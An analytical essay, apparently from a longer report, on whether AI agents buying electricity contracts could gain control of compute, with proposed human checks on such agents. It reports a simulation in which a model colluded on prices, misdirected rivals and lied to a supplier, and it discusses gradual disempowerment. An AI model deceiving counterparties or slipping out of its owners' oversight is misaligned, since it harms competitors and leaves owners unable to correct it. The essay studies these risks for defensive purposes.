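An AI agent that only advises a company can still influence which contracts the company signs. If it recommends three contracts and leaves out a fourth, the buyers may never consider the fourth. It could also steer them toward long terms and large options without saying anything false. But the company can get a second opinion, and it keeps the contracts if it stops using the agent.

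The risk grows if rival companies use the same adviser. A single AI system advising Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could influence the contracts for more than a quarter of PJM's nuclear capacity without holding any of them itself. If it passed one company's plans to another, it could also help them coordinate, which competition law might treat like any other exchange of secrets between rivals. The four companies would still decide who used the computing power.

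An agent that directs a company through people has more power because nobody seriously reviews its choices. Little changes formally, since corporate law requires directors to be human and those directors remain responsible for what they approve. Sellers and lenders see a familiar company with a good credit rating, so they have no reason to ask more questions than usual. The owners' ability to replace the agent is the main protection left, and it helps only if they notice a problem and still know how to run the business without the agent.

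An agent with its own legal entity would be free of its owners' control but could no longer rely on their credit. It would have to earn or borrow its first few hundred million dollars, and a seller would probably demand cash as security. US banks also generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. A dishonest agent could hire someone to pretend to be in charge, but an agent constrained never to lie would find it harder to operate through its own legal entity.

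### What experiments with AI agents show

Nobody has tested an AI agent on a billion-dollar power contract. The closest experiments involve vending machines, small shops and simulated markets.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested AI models on running a simulated vending machine business built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day, and could order stock, set prices and email suppliers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Models often failed because they lost track of deliveries and then acted on the mistake for weeks.

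Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15.

Newer models did better in a second phase, which included an unplanned test of a forward contract. An employee proposed agreeing now on the price of a large delivery of onions in January. The agent and the AI "chief executive" supervising it were both keen, until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. An agent that intends to obey the law can still miss an obscure rule, and many more rules apply to electricity than to onions.

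By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,018 in a later version of the simulation, where it was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. At that rate, it would need about 40,000 vending machines to pay for the 500 MW contract. Its methods are more relevant than its profits. In a version with competitors, it got them to agree on prices and sent them to expensive suppliers while keeping its own good ones secret. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them.

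In this run, a model raised its rivals' costs, the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, without being instructed to. But the run is weak evidence about how an honest agent would behave, because the model lied and its instructions encouraged ruthlessness. There were also signs that it had identified its setting as a simulation. The run is better evidence that designers can't assume an agent will follow side constraints.

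Tellidou and Bakirtzis's *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007) examines simpler programs that learn by trial and error. The programs acted as power plant owners bidding in repeated hourly auctions. When there were few competitors, they could learn to hold back capacity and raise the price without communicating.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar effect in a general market. Two pricing programs earned 70–90% of the extra profit they could have made by acting as a monopoly. With four programs, the figure fell to 56%.

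Those programs needed about 850,000 rounds, on average, to settle on their strategies. An hourly electricity market would take 97 years to run that many rounds, and a company signs only a few 20-year contracts a year. An agent is therefore unlikely to achieve a lock-up by trial and error. A language model doesn't need trial and error, since Opus 4.6 could propose a price agreement by email. The electricity and pricing studies also concern sellers, whereas a buyer seeking a lock-up would have to get past lenders, regulators and wary reactor owners, which none of the experiments included.

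### Checks on AI buyers

Large electricity contracts are unusually easy to supervise because there are so few of them. If five people spent a month reviewing a $6.4 billion contract, their salaries would be a tiny fraction of its cost. A company that uses AI in its buying could:

- limit the total the agent may commit, counting options and extensions as well as signed output;
- have people approve any exclusivity clause or idle connection separately, with a written reason;
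- get a second analysis from a different developer's model, or from staff who haven't seen the first;
- keep records of the alternatives the agent rejected;
- compare everything it holds with what its data centers use, once a year.

The comparison with actual use matters most for detecting a lock-up, because each contract can look reasonable even when the total does not. These checks protect a company from its own agent, but they don't protect rivals if the company itself wants to exclude them. An agent that obeyed such a company would make the exclusion worse.

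Sellers can protect themselves by asking who controls the buyer. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if an AI agent with no regard for the law leads a person into a bad contract, the person should be able to cancel it. They also propose digital IDs showing that an agent has passed a test of whether it follows the law, so that others could refuse to deal with agents without one. Cancellation would be most useful before a data center depends on the power.

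Lawsuits and insurance may be a weaker check. Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI pointed out that liability makes insured companies more careful only if insurers can price or reduce the risk, and that this doesn't seem to have worked well in cybersecurity. A rival that can't get electricity may also have nobody to sue if the purchase was lawful.

### Whether such slow contracts would suit an agent

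An agent that needs compute has better options than a 20-year power purchase agreement. It can rent servers today, while a reactor contract may not start until 2029. That delay would give utilities, regulators and competitors years to notice an unusual buyer. The contract would also outlast many generations of AI models. If an agent signed in 2026, nothing would guarantee that its successor would share its goals, or that its owners would still be using it when delivery began.

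This objection is strong against a scenario in which an agent secretly plans a takeover through the power market, but weaker against a gradual change that nobody plans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy and government simply because AI systems replace them in one role after another. Each replacement can be legal, public and sensible for the company making it.

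A company might gradually lose control of its electricity buying to AI, starting with a system that forecasts prices better than the staff do. Managers would accept its recommendations more often, then stop checking them, and eventually cut the team that could have checked them. Slow contracts wouldn't prevent this, because the company can wait for them even if no single model can. Long terms could make the process harder to reverse, because a company that regained control in 2035 would still be paying for contracts it signed in 2028.

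Kulveit and colleagues are writing about society as a whole, and several more things would have to happen for one agent to gain control of compute. Competing companies would still hold the contracts, and they may use different AI systems. One system would have to become the trusted buyer for most of them, pursue an aim of its own across all of them, and remain in place after the companies' owners saw the results. The owners could still overrule it, but a company that had dismissed its electricity buyers might need a year or more to hire and train replacements.
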